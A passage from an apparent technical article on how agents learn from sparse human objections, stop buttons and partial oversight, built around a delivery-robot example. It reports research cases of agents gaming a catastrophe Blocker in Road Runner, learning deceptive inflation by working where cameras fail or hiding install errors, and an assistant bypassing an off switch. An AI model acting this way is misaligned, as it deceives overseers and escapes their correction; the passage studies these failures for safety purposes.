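The results were worse in Road Runner because the agent could score more points by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented this for a while. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, a position the Blocker evidently didn't classify as dangerous. The delivery robot has a similar incentive, since its task reward is highest for the street. If its Blocker had been trained on the street only in daylight, the robot might learn to set off at dusk.

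The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20. Because there were so few examples of catastrophes, checking the labels was a very good use of human time.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker with a simple product:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

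Here t_human is the time a person spends on one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, and their product is a little over four hours.

But ρ is the same as the waiting time 1/p, and it grows as the agent learns. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly stopped trying to move the paddle to the forbidden area at the bottom of the screen, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days of nonstop watching. The team also considered Montezuma's Revenge, with falling off a ledge as the catastrophe. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

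The best time to collect objections is therefore early. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns faster can take more human time, because it stops making mistakes before there are enough of them to train the Blocker. They suggest starting with an agent that seeks out catastrophes. This is reasonable in a simulator or when a person blocks each action before it takes effect, but not when the supervisor can press stop only after the robot has entered the street. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation, but the system that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

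Other systems respond differently to the alarm. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker either substituted a fixed action or made the agent choose again. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy trained on human demonstrations. The agent then learns from that policy's actions.

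*UniIntervene++* trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's own policy. This agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a backup. Because the agent keeps learning, it could in principle adapt to new tricks like the one in Road Runner, which a frozen Blocker can't. However, a person who seldom has to step in will also supply few corrections.

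### Asking instead of waiting

An agent that asks people questions can get feedback even when it is behaving well. But it has to choose its questions carefully, because people won't answer many. One simple way to choose, used in RLSF, is to show the evaluator only episodes with new states.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) also choose the form of the question. Their robot is given its task but not the side effects that people mind, such as broken vases. It initially treats all its actions as harmless.

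The robot first sorts states into clusters with similar features and divides its questions equally among them. It then gives more questions to the clusters where the latest answers differed most from its earlier predictions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but every cluster gets at least one. Suppose the delivery robot had given a probability of 10% to its supervisor's answers about grass, but 90% to her answers about paving and towpath. If it had 12 questions, it would ask ten about grass and one about each of the others.

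The robot then picks one feedback format for the whole batch. It might ask the person to approve or reject some actions, say how bad the rejected ones are, correct the robot as it moves, pick the safer of two actions, or demonstrate a safe one. The choice depends on how informative each format has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for formats the robot has rarely used.

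In four simulated tasks, this method caused about as little harm as the best rival ways of asking, or less. It also made the robot slower. In a city navigation task, the robot took an average of 49.2 steps to reach the goal, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects. Most of that increase was unavoidable, since a robot that knew every penalty in advance needed 51.4. In another task, though, the robot using this method took 63.0 steps, while the fully informed robot took only 54.5.

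Learning from approvals and rejections, the format closest to a plain objection, took many more answers than learning from corrections. It worked much better when combined with corrections. Demonstrations helped more before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task, so the best order would be hard to choose in advance.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how likely the person is to respond in each format. Simulated people gave nearly all the answers. If a real supervisor tired of questions, both the accuracy and the response rate would change.

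### Which situations deserve a label

A related problem arises when the agent already has a large store of recorded behaviour but someone can label only part of it. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with true numerical rewards instead of objections. They revealed the rewards for a limited number of chosen states, set all other rewards to zero (or the lowest possible value) and trained a policy on the result.

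The table shows the average score in four small tasks with half the states labelled. "Guided" labelling starts with common states and gradually shifts to those that lead to the most valuable state found so far.

| Task | Common in the data | Common under the current policy | Random | Guided | Best half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 7.2 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 15.4 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
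| CliffWalk | −166 | −87 | −1,236 | −133 | −75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Choosing which states to label at random worked very badly beside a cliff, probably because it left some of the dangerous squares unlabelled. It worked by far the best in TwoRooms, where the agent has to get from one room to another through a bottleneck that rarely appears in the data. The street is similarly rare for the delivery robot, which at first takes it on only 5% of its runs, so a supervisor who labels the most common situations would spend half her effort on the sidewalk.

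A greedy method came close to the best choice of states. It adds one state at a time, always the one that most improves the resulting policy. To choose 25 states out of 50, it tests fewer than a thousand combinations instead of 126 trillion. But each test requires measuring how well a policy does under the true reward, which someone short of feedback can't do.

The best sets shared some features that a supervisor could use without any such tests. They included states with penalties even when the budget was small, which suggests using scarce labels on hazards, and objections can mark those. The sets also included states on and near the best route, so that the agent could recover after a slip, but objections can't mark that route.

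### Gaps are worse than errors

*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* measured how learning slows as feedback becomes sparser. A simulated teacher told a robot in a maze whether its actions were right or wrong, but only for some combinations of state and action. The table gives the number of steps within which the robot had learned the maze in 99% of successful runs.

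| Combinations rated | Ratings only | With a task reward | With gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 393 | 393 | 39 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 605 | 42 |
| 70% | 16,000 | 9,904 | 55 |
| 50% | Never learned | 14,000 | 78 |
| 10% | Never learned | 24,000 | 1,349 |

Leaving out a tenth of the ratings made learning from ratings alone 28 times slower, and leaving out 70% made it fail in 414 of 1,000 runs. Adding a task reward prevented these failures, but missing ratings still slowed learning. With few ratings, the robot learned barely faster than from the task reward alone, which took 25,000 steps.

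Wrong ratings did much less damage than missing ones. When the teacher rated everything, the robot needed 871 steps with 10% of the ratings wrong and 5,681 with 30% wrong. This is probably because a later rating can correct a wrong one, whereas the missing ratings left the same combinations unrated throughout. A supervisor who stops one lawn run in four is therefore easier to learn from than one who stops every street run and never reacts to the lawn.

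The gestures in the last column are a way to make each piece of feedback useful in more states. The teacher pointed to tell the robot what to do, but the robot didn't know at first what any gesture meant. Once it had worked out from the ratings that a gesture meant "left", it could use that meaning in every state where the teacher made the same gesture. The study's first author also taught a real robot to sort objects this way. In the harder version of the task, the gestures cut the number of negative ratings per session from 296 to 33 and the training time from 67 minutes to 31, though the teacher had to make about 50 gestures. These figures are averages over only four sessions with one expert teacher, but the reductions are large.

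### The trap of one-sided correction

Making the most of each objection has a danger of its own. Suppose the delivery robot gives up a route after a single objection, and the supervisor accidentally stops 1% of acceptable runs. The chance that it drops a good route within n visits is:

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

For 100 visits, this is 63%. Like RLSF's excessive caution, the mistake then lasts because the robot avoids the route and never finds out that the stop was an accident.

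The robot is most likely to fall into this trap on the routes it uses most, so it is most likely to lose its best route, the sidewalk. If it kept its initial habits for its first 200 runs, it would take the sidewalk about 100 times and the canal path about 40 times. It would then have a 63% chance of an accidental stop on the sidewalk and a 33% chance on the canal path.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. A learner that repeats whatever has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, much as someone who has burned a hand might avoid even cold stoves. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduces it, but the learner also sticks with bad options for longer.

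Trying a route less often instead of dropping it doesn't remove the bias. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) imagines a learner who samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A first average of 1 moves to about 0.17, on average, after ten more samples, while a first average of −1 moves only to about −0.67 after one more. Learners' final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero.

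Using Bayes' rule carefully helps only partly. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but in his standard case most learners still end up underestimating the option, while a few overestimate it by a larger amount. So a delivery robot with a perfect feedback model could still be too wary of the sidewalk.

### Tasting apples

Computer scientists call the same problem *apple tasting*. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long gave this name, in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), to learning in which feedback comes only after the learner accepts something. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a packing plant worker who judges apples by their looks and can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the worker never finds out about the second kind.

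Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, worked out what this costs. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in another paper called *Apple Tasting*, restate the result. Take an ordinary learner that hears the truth about every apple, and suppose it would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. A version of it that gets feedback only from tasting can keep its average number of mistakes over T apples to:

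$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}$$

If M₊ = 5, M₋ = 1 and T = 10,000, the limit rises from 6 mistakes to 205. The square root comes from a trade-off. If the learner tastes a fraction q of the apples it would otherwise discard, it wastes up to qT tastes on bad apples and discards about 1/q good apples before discovering each hidden mistake. The total, qT + M₋/q, is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which here is 1%. The learner then wastes about 100 tastes and discards about 100 good apples.

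How many mistakes a learner makes depends heavily on whether good or bad options are rare. Raman and colleagues give the example of an endless variety of apples. If exactly one kind is bad, the learner can taste everything until it finds that kind and make only one mistake, but its mistakes keep growing with the number of apples if exactly one kind is good. A robot whose options are mostly acceptable should therefore start by permitting all of them and then remove the exceptions, as long as a first mistake isn't disastrous.

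*Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives the first widely applicable method that makes no random choices, and its limit also grows roughly with the square root of T. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which apple to judge next, much as the robot chooses its own routes.

But tasting an apple reveals whether it is good, while a supervisor's silence during a run doesn't reveal whether the run was acceptable. The theory also counts every mistake equally, although a run down the street does far more harm than an unnecessary detour along the canal.

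### Getting out of the trap

The robot could wait for several objections before it drops a route. If it waits for three, the chance of losing a good route within 100 visits falls from 63% to 8%. But accidents add up, so with a fixed count the chance rises to 88% within 500 visits. The robot also keeps bad routes longer. If the supervisor stops 5% of faulty runs, three objections to the street take 60 runs on average instead of 20.

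A better method is to weigh objections against silent runs. With the same supervisor, one objection favours a fault by 5 to 1, and each silent run favours an acceptable route by about 1.04 to 1. If the robot starts with even odds and completes 100 silent sidewalk runs, a single objection still leaves odds of 12 to 1 that the sidewalk is acceptable, so the robot should keep using it. But if the objection comes on the first run, the robot needs 39 silent runs to get back to even odds, and it can collect them only by taking a route that is probably bad.

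Cautious revisits would collect that evidence slowly. If the robot tries a dropped route once in every 100 runs, 39 silent visits take 3,900 runs. If the supervisor stops half of all faulty runs, six silent visits are enough, and they take 600 runs. Each revisit loses 5 points compared with the sidewalk if the route turns out to be the lawn, and 10 if it is the street. That might be tolerable for ruts in the grass, especially if the robot revisits only when it knows someone is watching, but not for anything the supervisor would call a catastrophe.

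The robot can get evidence much more easily by asking. If the supervisor answers "Did you mean to stop me there?" correctly 95% of the time, her answer shifts the odds by 19 to 1, about as much as 71 silent runs, and nobody has to take the risk of using the street to get it. Each question needs a penalty, or the robot may ask questions rather than work, as Cursor's Composer did when it asked for clarification instead of making risky edits. A supervisor who gets a question after every stop may also quit answering. The robot should save its questions for stops that contradict a long record of silent runs, such as the first stop on the sidewalk.

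## When the agent or the supervisor sees only part

A supervisor who stops a sidewalk robot after a hundred runs without an objection may have seen a child that its camera missed, or she may have mistaken a shadow for a child. The robot may lack information about what she wants or about its surroundings, and she may lack information about what it did. More objections help the robot learn what she wants, but they can worsen the problems caused by her incomplete view of its behavior.

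### The hidden reward as a hidden state

An MDP whose state is hidden from the agent is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Ω(o|s′,a) is the probability of observation o when action a leads to state s′. The agent keeps a *belief* b, which gives each possible state a probability, and updates it after every step:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Omega(o|s',a)\sum_s T(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\,|\,b,a)}$$

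This is Bayes' rule with a prediction step added. The sum uses the transition probabilities T to give the probability of each next state after the action, and multiplying by Ω gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its next choice.

An unknown reward fits this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement* (Doshi, Pineau and Roy, 2008) pairs the ordinary state s, which changes from step to step, with a hidden model m, which includes the reward and stays fixed. For the delivery robot, an objection is an observation whose probability comes from the feedback model.

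Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its supervisor minds ruts in the lawn. If she minds, she stops 25% of lawn runs, and if she doesn't, she stops 1% by accident. One lawn run that she doesn't stop lowers the probability that she minds to 43%, and five lower it to 20%. If she then stops the sixth, the probability rises to 86%. Sidewalk runs leave it unchanged, so the robot can learn whether she minds only by crossing the lawn or by asking her.

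### When a risky run is worth it

A lawn run is worth −1 if she minds and 5 if she doesn't, while the sidewalk is worth 4 either way. For a single run, the lawn has the higher expected value only if the chance that she minds is below one in six. A robot with many runs ahead can reasonably try the lawn at a higher risk than that, because if she doesn't mind, it can earn an extra point on every later run.

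Consider a robot that takes the lawn until the first stop and the sidewalk from then on, and ignore accidental stops. If she doesn't mind, this plan is worth 5/(1 − γ). If she does mind and stops a share q of lawn runs, its value V satisfies:

$$V = -1 + \gamma\left[\,q\,\frac{4}{1-\gamma} + (1-q)\,V\right]$$

Always taking the sidewalk is worth 4/(1 − γ). The table shows the highest probability that she minds at which the experiment is still worthwhile. With a discount γ of 0.9, the robot looks roughly ten runs ahead, and with 0.99, roughly a hundred.

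| Share of lawn runs she stops if she minds | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 95% |
| 25% | 39% | 84% |
| 5% | 22% | 54% |
| 0% | 17% | 17% |

Sparse objections make experiments more harmful, because the robot may do damage many times before the supervisor objects. The greater the possible harm, the less willing the robot should be to experiment. If a bad lawn run were worth −100 instead of −1, a robot with γ = 0.9 and a supervisor who stops a quarter of such runs should try the lawn only if the chance that she minds is below 3%.

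*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) considers problems with a fixed hidden state and measures an agent's *regret*, which is the value it could expect if it knew the state minus the value it expects without knowing. With even odds and γ = 0.9, a robot that knew her wishes would expect 45 points. If she stops only a quarter of lawn runs, the experiment isn't worthwhile, so a robot that doesn't know her wishes stays on the sidewalk, where it expects 40 points and has a regret of 5. A truthful answer to one question would be worth up to 5 points.

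### Asking when the expected loss is too high

Planning over every possible belief quickly becomes impractical. Doshi and colleagues could do it for a small dialogue problem with four possible reward levels, but not with 48. Their shortcut draws a sample of possible models and calculates the expected loss from each action:

$$L(a) = \sum_m p(m)\,\big[\,Q_m(a^*_m) - Q_m(a)\,\big]$$

Here a*ₘ is the best action if model m is true, and Qₘ is the value of an action under that model, given the agent's current belief about the state. The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss. If that loss is below the penalty for asking a question, ξ, it takes that action. Otherwise it asks an expert whether the action it thinks best is right. If the expert says no, the agent proposes the next best, and so on until it gets a yes.

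With even odds about the lawn, the sidewalk has an expected loss of 0.5, because the robot has a 50% chance of giving up one point. The lawn has an expected loss of 2.5. The robot therefore asks when the penalty for asking is 0.3, but takes the sidewalk without asking when the penalty is 1.

Under this rule, the agent asks too rarely. The rule counts only the loss from the next action, as though the uncertainty about the model will be gone afterwards, but a robot that keeps to the sidewalk learns nothing and loses the same half point on every run. It therefore doesn't ask a question with a penalty of 1, even when the answer is worth 5. The agent also never takes a risky run to learn about the reward, so it can learn about the reward only by asking.

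Doshi and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible reward, so lower is better. The passive learner updated its models of the environment from experience but asked no questions. None of the agents saw their rewards.

| Problem | No learning | Passive learner | Learner that asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 46.5 | 50.7 | 33.3 |
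| Shuttle | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Gridworld | 33.1 | 102 | 21.4 |
| Hallway | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

In every problem, the agent improved only when it could ask questions. In Hallway, though, it was still asking at nearly every step after 50 attempts, until the researchers told it which positions could follow which. Doshi and colleagues argue that the questions must eventually stop, since each answer rules out at least one of a finite number of reward settings. But with four unknown rewards between −6 and 4, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.5, there are 1.6 billion such settings.

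The expert in these tests was a program that knew the true model. Its answers carried more information than a stop does. A "no" to the canal path in these tests means some other route is better, whereas a stop on the canal path usually means the robot shouldn't be there. Every series of questions also ends with a yes, which tells the agent what to do.

### When feedback exists but nobody delivers it

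*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the *monitored* Markov decision process in which the environment produces a reward at every step, but a second process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees it. When the monitor hides the reward, the agent receives a blank, written ⊥. If a human supervisor goes home, the agent receives only blanks, but its task stays the same and the hidden rewards still count.

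An unobserved reward differs from a reward of zero. RLIF treats silence from the supervisor as a reward of zero, its highest reward, so an agent trained that way would do best by working where nobody watches. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) also distinguishes unobserved rewards from the usual kind of partial observability, in which the agent can't see the state. In a Mon-MDP, the agent sees the state but may not see the reward.

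The monitor can have states and actions of its own, so an agent can plan to get feedback. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can press a button that makes rewards visible but carries a small penalty. A small coin lies nearby and a large one farther away. Many learning algorithms encourage exploration by assuming that anything unfamiliar is valuable. An agent using such an algorithm keeps taking the nearer coin, because without the button both coins stay unfamiliar and seem equally valuable. To learn which coin is worth more, it has to press the button first, even though doing so seems to bring only a penalty.

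Kazemipour and colleagues give each action a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N counts only the occasions on which the agent saw the reward. If an action's reward is never visible, N stays at zero, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent would keep trying the action forever. Their algorithm therefore assumes the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward the agent has never seen. It also sets aside some episodes to find out which rewards the agent can observe, so that it doesn't make this assumption too soon.

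The algorithm provably approaches the best policy for the worst case, in which every permanently hidden reward is as low as it could be. It also learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than 48 benchmarks. The drawback is that the agent may pass up something good. In the paper's illustration, an agent that can never see the result of going left avoids going left, even if a treasure chest is there. For the delivery robot, the canal path without a video feed gets the worst possible score, which does no harm because the sidewalk is better. If every route were out of camera view, however, the robot would stay at the depot, where a camera can see it.

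The theory assumes that the agent can tell a blank from a reward. A stop button alone doesn't let it do that, so the model fits only if the agent also knows when the supervisor is watching, as the robot in the curtain experiment does.

### When two situations look the same to the agent

In a version of the half-reseeded lawn example, the supervisor objects to ruts only in the reseeded north half. The robot reaches that half from one depot door and the south half from another, but the two halves look the same on its camera.

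A robot that uses only the current picture has to average the two cases. If it starts from each door equally often, a lawn run is worth −1 half the time and 5 the other half, or 2 on average, so the robot always takes the sidewalk. It might also attribute the seemingly inconsistent objections to carelessness, even though the supervisor has been consistent.

Memory can separate the two cases. Suppose the robot reads the sign on the door correctly 90% of the time and remembers it. When the sign said "south", the lawn is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4, slightly more than the sidewalk. When it said "north", the lawn is worth −0.4. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, write this expected reward as:

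$$r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

They point out that two histories can end in the same observation but different beliefs, and so different expected rewards. A reward model that looks only at the latest observation can't represent this difference, however much feedback it gets.

A belief is only as good as the model behind it, and the agent usually has to learn that model from data. Errors in the model distort the belief, and a distorted belief enters the next update, so they can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, under certain conditions, the average error in the belief after t steps is at most:

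$$c\;\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

The constant c grows with the errors in the learned model. κ_P measures how much the next-state probabilities overlap for any two current states. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to the next and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ is the same measure for observations. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c. With κ_P = 0.6 and the same κ_Φ, α reaches 1 and the error is no longer guaranteed to stay bounded.

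The guarantee thus requires a world whose state soon stops depending on its past, so that old mistakes stop mattering. A fixed hidden state doesn't meet this requirement. If the lawn stays reseeded all season, κ_P is 0 and α can't be below 1, whatever the observations are like. The same is true of a reward treated as a fixed hidden state. An agent may still learn well in such cases, but this theorem doesn't show that it will.

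### From comparisons to objections

Zolnouri and Cayci study rewards learned from people's comparisons of two trajectories, and they split the error in the learned reward into three parts. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from an inaccurate model of the environment, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the data are uninformative.

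The result about beliefs doesn't depend on the kind of feedback, so it also applies to an agent that learns from objections. The warning about bad models should apply too. A robot that misreads the door signs will attribute some of its stops to the wrong half of the lawn, and further stops won't correct how it reads the signs.

The bound on the reward itself doesn't carry over directly. An error that adds the same amount to two runs cancels out when they are compared, but it counts in full for an objection, which depends on the level of a single run. The proof would need a feedback model for stops, such as the one Baur and colleagues use alongside their model of comparisons, and it would have to allow for silence.

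Takeovers are easier to turn into preferences than bare stops, because a stop doesn't show which action the human would have preferred. *OHP-RL* (2026), a method for real robot arms, treats the task as a POMDP because cameras and joint sensors don't show the full state. It turns human interventions into preferences between actions and trains a gate that controls how strongly those preferences guide the policy.

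Many agents use a recurrent neural network instead of calculating beliefs. The network carries a summary of the past from step to step and has to learn what to keep in it. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tested whether such a summary should also represent uncertainty. The agent had to guess a hidden label from observations whose noise varied from episode to episode, and could choose when to stop observing. The version that tracked its uncertainty did best when the test was noisier than the training. The paper describes this as a pilot and doesn't claim that the approach is better in general.

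An agent with a memory may still fail to store the right things in it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained recurrent agents on tasks with a known hidden state and checked whether their networks had learned to represent it. With sparse rewards, how much reward an agent earned was only weakly related to how well it had learned the hidden state. The obstacles were credit assignment and the design of the reward, not a lack of network capacity. Sparse objections would presumably make it just as hard to learn that the door sign matters.

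### When harm happens out of view

Suppose instead that the robot has perfect sensors and the supervisor's view is limited. Route A does 1 unit of harm on every run, and she sees it 90% of the time. Route B does 3 units, and she sees it 10% of the time. When she sees harm, she gives a penalty of the same size.

| Route | Harm per run | Chance she sees it | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
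| B | 3 | 10% | 0.3 |

An agent that minimizes penalties takes route B and does three times as much harm as it would on route A. Further runs only make the agent more certain, mistakenly, that B is better. A plain stop button makes the error worse, because the supervisor would stop A nine times as often as B.

Uneven visibility does more damage here than an inattentive supervisor would. If she saw 10% of the harm on both routes, the average penalties would be 0.1 and 0.3, and the agent would learn to rank the routes correctly, though slowly.

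If the agent knows the supervisor's chance of seeing the harm on each route, it can divide the route's average penalty by that chance and recover the true figures of 1 and 3. But if it wrongly thinks she sees 30% of the harm on route B, it estimates the harm at 1 and considers the routes equal. The correction also needs enough data, because after 20 runs on B there is a 12% chance that she has seen no harm, which leaves the corrected estimate at zero. If she never sees route B, no correction is possible.

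### Learning to look good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of such errors. The evaluator sees an observation of each trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and judges the trajectory by its average value under that belief. An ordinary learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns how good each trajectory looks, G_obs, instead of how good it is, G.

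For any policy π, let J_obs(π) be how good its behaviour looks on average, and J(π) how good it is. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the evaluator overrates its trajectories, counting those she underrates as zero, and E⁻(π) is the average amount by which she underrates them. Then:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose the agent learns the policy that looks best, and this policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best policy. By the equation, its E⁺ must be higher, or its E⁻ lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ that makes a policy look better *deceptive inflation*. They call a fall in E⁻ *overjustification* if it comes with a lower true value, because the agent gives up something useful to make a better impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if each state always produces the same observation.

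A delivery robot shows deceptive inflation if it takes the canal path because the video feed drops out there. It shows overjustification if it takes a slower route past every camera so that the supervisor can see how careful it is. Neither definition requires intent.

The theorem concerns comparisons, and Lang and colleagues extend it to DPO. The equation holds for any score based on what the evaluator sees, including one learned from objections. It also matters for the thumbs-down button, because a chatbot's users usually don't see the web pages behind its answer. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

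### Modelling what the supervisor believes

If the agent knows how the supervisor interprets what she sees, it can attach her feedback to what she thinks happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that held itself between the camera and a ball. Evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A learner that knew of their mistake could have concluded that they like grasping. Similarly, if the delivery supervisor stops a run because she wrongly thinks the robot is on the lawn, the robot should learn that she dislikes runs across the lawn.

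This may still leave some of the reward undetermined. Suppose the feed fails along the whole canal, and the supervisor thinks there is an 80% chance of a clean run and a 20% chance that the robot has knocked over a bicycle. If a clean run is worth 1 and a knocked bicycle −9, she values the blank screen at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. She would give the same feedback if a clean run were worth −2 and a knocked bicycle 3, but a robot that learned those values would try to knock over bicycles.

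Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of all changes to the reward that average to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever she observes. They prove that when the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, unlimited comparisons from her determine the reward except for changes within the ambiguity and a constant added to the reward of every trajectory.

Further kinds of observation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the robot also has a microphone, and that after a thud the supervisor puts the chance of a knocked bicycle at 90%. She then values the run at −8. With c for a clean run and k for a knocked bicycle, her feedback gives two equations:

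$$0.8c + 0.2k = -1, \qquad 0.1c + 0.9k = -8$$

The only solution is c = 1 and k = −9. The microphone doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it changes her belief and the robot knows by how much.

Lang and colleagues also show that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. The size of the reward error depends on how different the observations are. If a thud makes her 90% sure of a knocked bicycle but the robot assumes 85%, it estimates k at −9.6. If a thud raises her probability only from 20% to 30% and the robot assumes 25%, the same five-point error gives an estimate of −17.

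Two simple simulations tested the idea. In both, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. In the CUDA task, the agent can suppress error messages. In the NumPy task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator finds annoying. The table shows what the agent learned to do.

| Task | What the evaluator infers from silence in the log | Ordinary learner | Learner that models her beliefs |
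|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 90% chance of success | Skips it | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 10% chance of success | Writes a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. But some ambiguity remained in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. The simulated evaluator also followed the learner's model exactly, and the learner knew her precise choice probabilities.

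Real supervisors don't assign probabilities to whole trajectories, and nobody could write down such beliefs for a complicated task. Lang and Forré therefore describe a supervisor's beliefs in terms of a few features, such as "damaged the grass" or "blocked the path". The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The learner doesn't need her exact features, as long as a weighted sum of its own features can reproduce each of hers in a way that agrees with her beliefs. They suggest that large pretrained models might supply such features, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

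### When an agent with private information should wait

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who may switch it off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and only the human knows which. Acting at once and switching off are both worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 on average, because the human allows the action only when it is good. This example assumes that she knows the action's value, so it doesn't settle whether the robot should let her decide when she can't see everything.

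Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give both the human and the assistant private information. In their main example, the assistant has code that deletes files. The human knows her operating system version, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and the payoff from not running it is 0.

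| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The pair then averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code. Old code then yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code yields 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the human refuses it. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch with old code, even though both want the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

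If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always wait without losing anything. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, it never needs to wait. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three system versions, showing her the full version number raised the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant, which had always waited before, then ran one kind of code without asking. Adding a limited channel for messages can also make the assistant wait less. But if the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is among the best policies.

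That suggests a better camera feed, or a short report from the robot before it crosses the lawn. The report has to be complete and honest, but the robot may not have an incentive to provide one. When a human doesn't consider why an assistant is asking, more information can lead her to worse decisions, so the assistant may do better by keeping her less informed.

Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, free human feedback, a rational human and a payoff that both sides share. They warn that this payoff may not include everything the human cares about. An agent that learns from objections doesn't even know the payoff and has to estimate it from her objections. If it learned from the average penalties in the two-route example, it would rate route B as less harmful and might take it without asking, even though she sees less on that route.

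## Judging whether the agent has learned enough

Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 runs without an objection. The company wants to stop paying someone to watch the robot, so it needs to know how much evidence those runs provide that the robot has learned enough.

### What 300 quiet runs prove

If the supervisor objects to a fraction p of runs, the chance of n quiet runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

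$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

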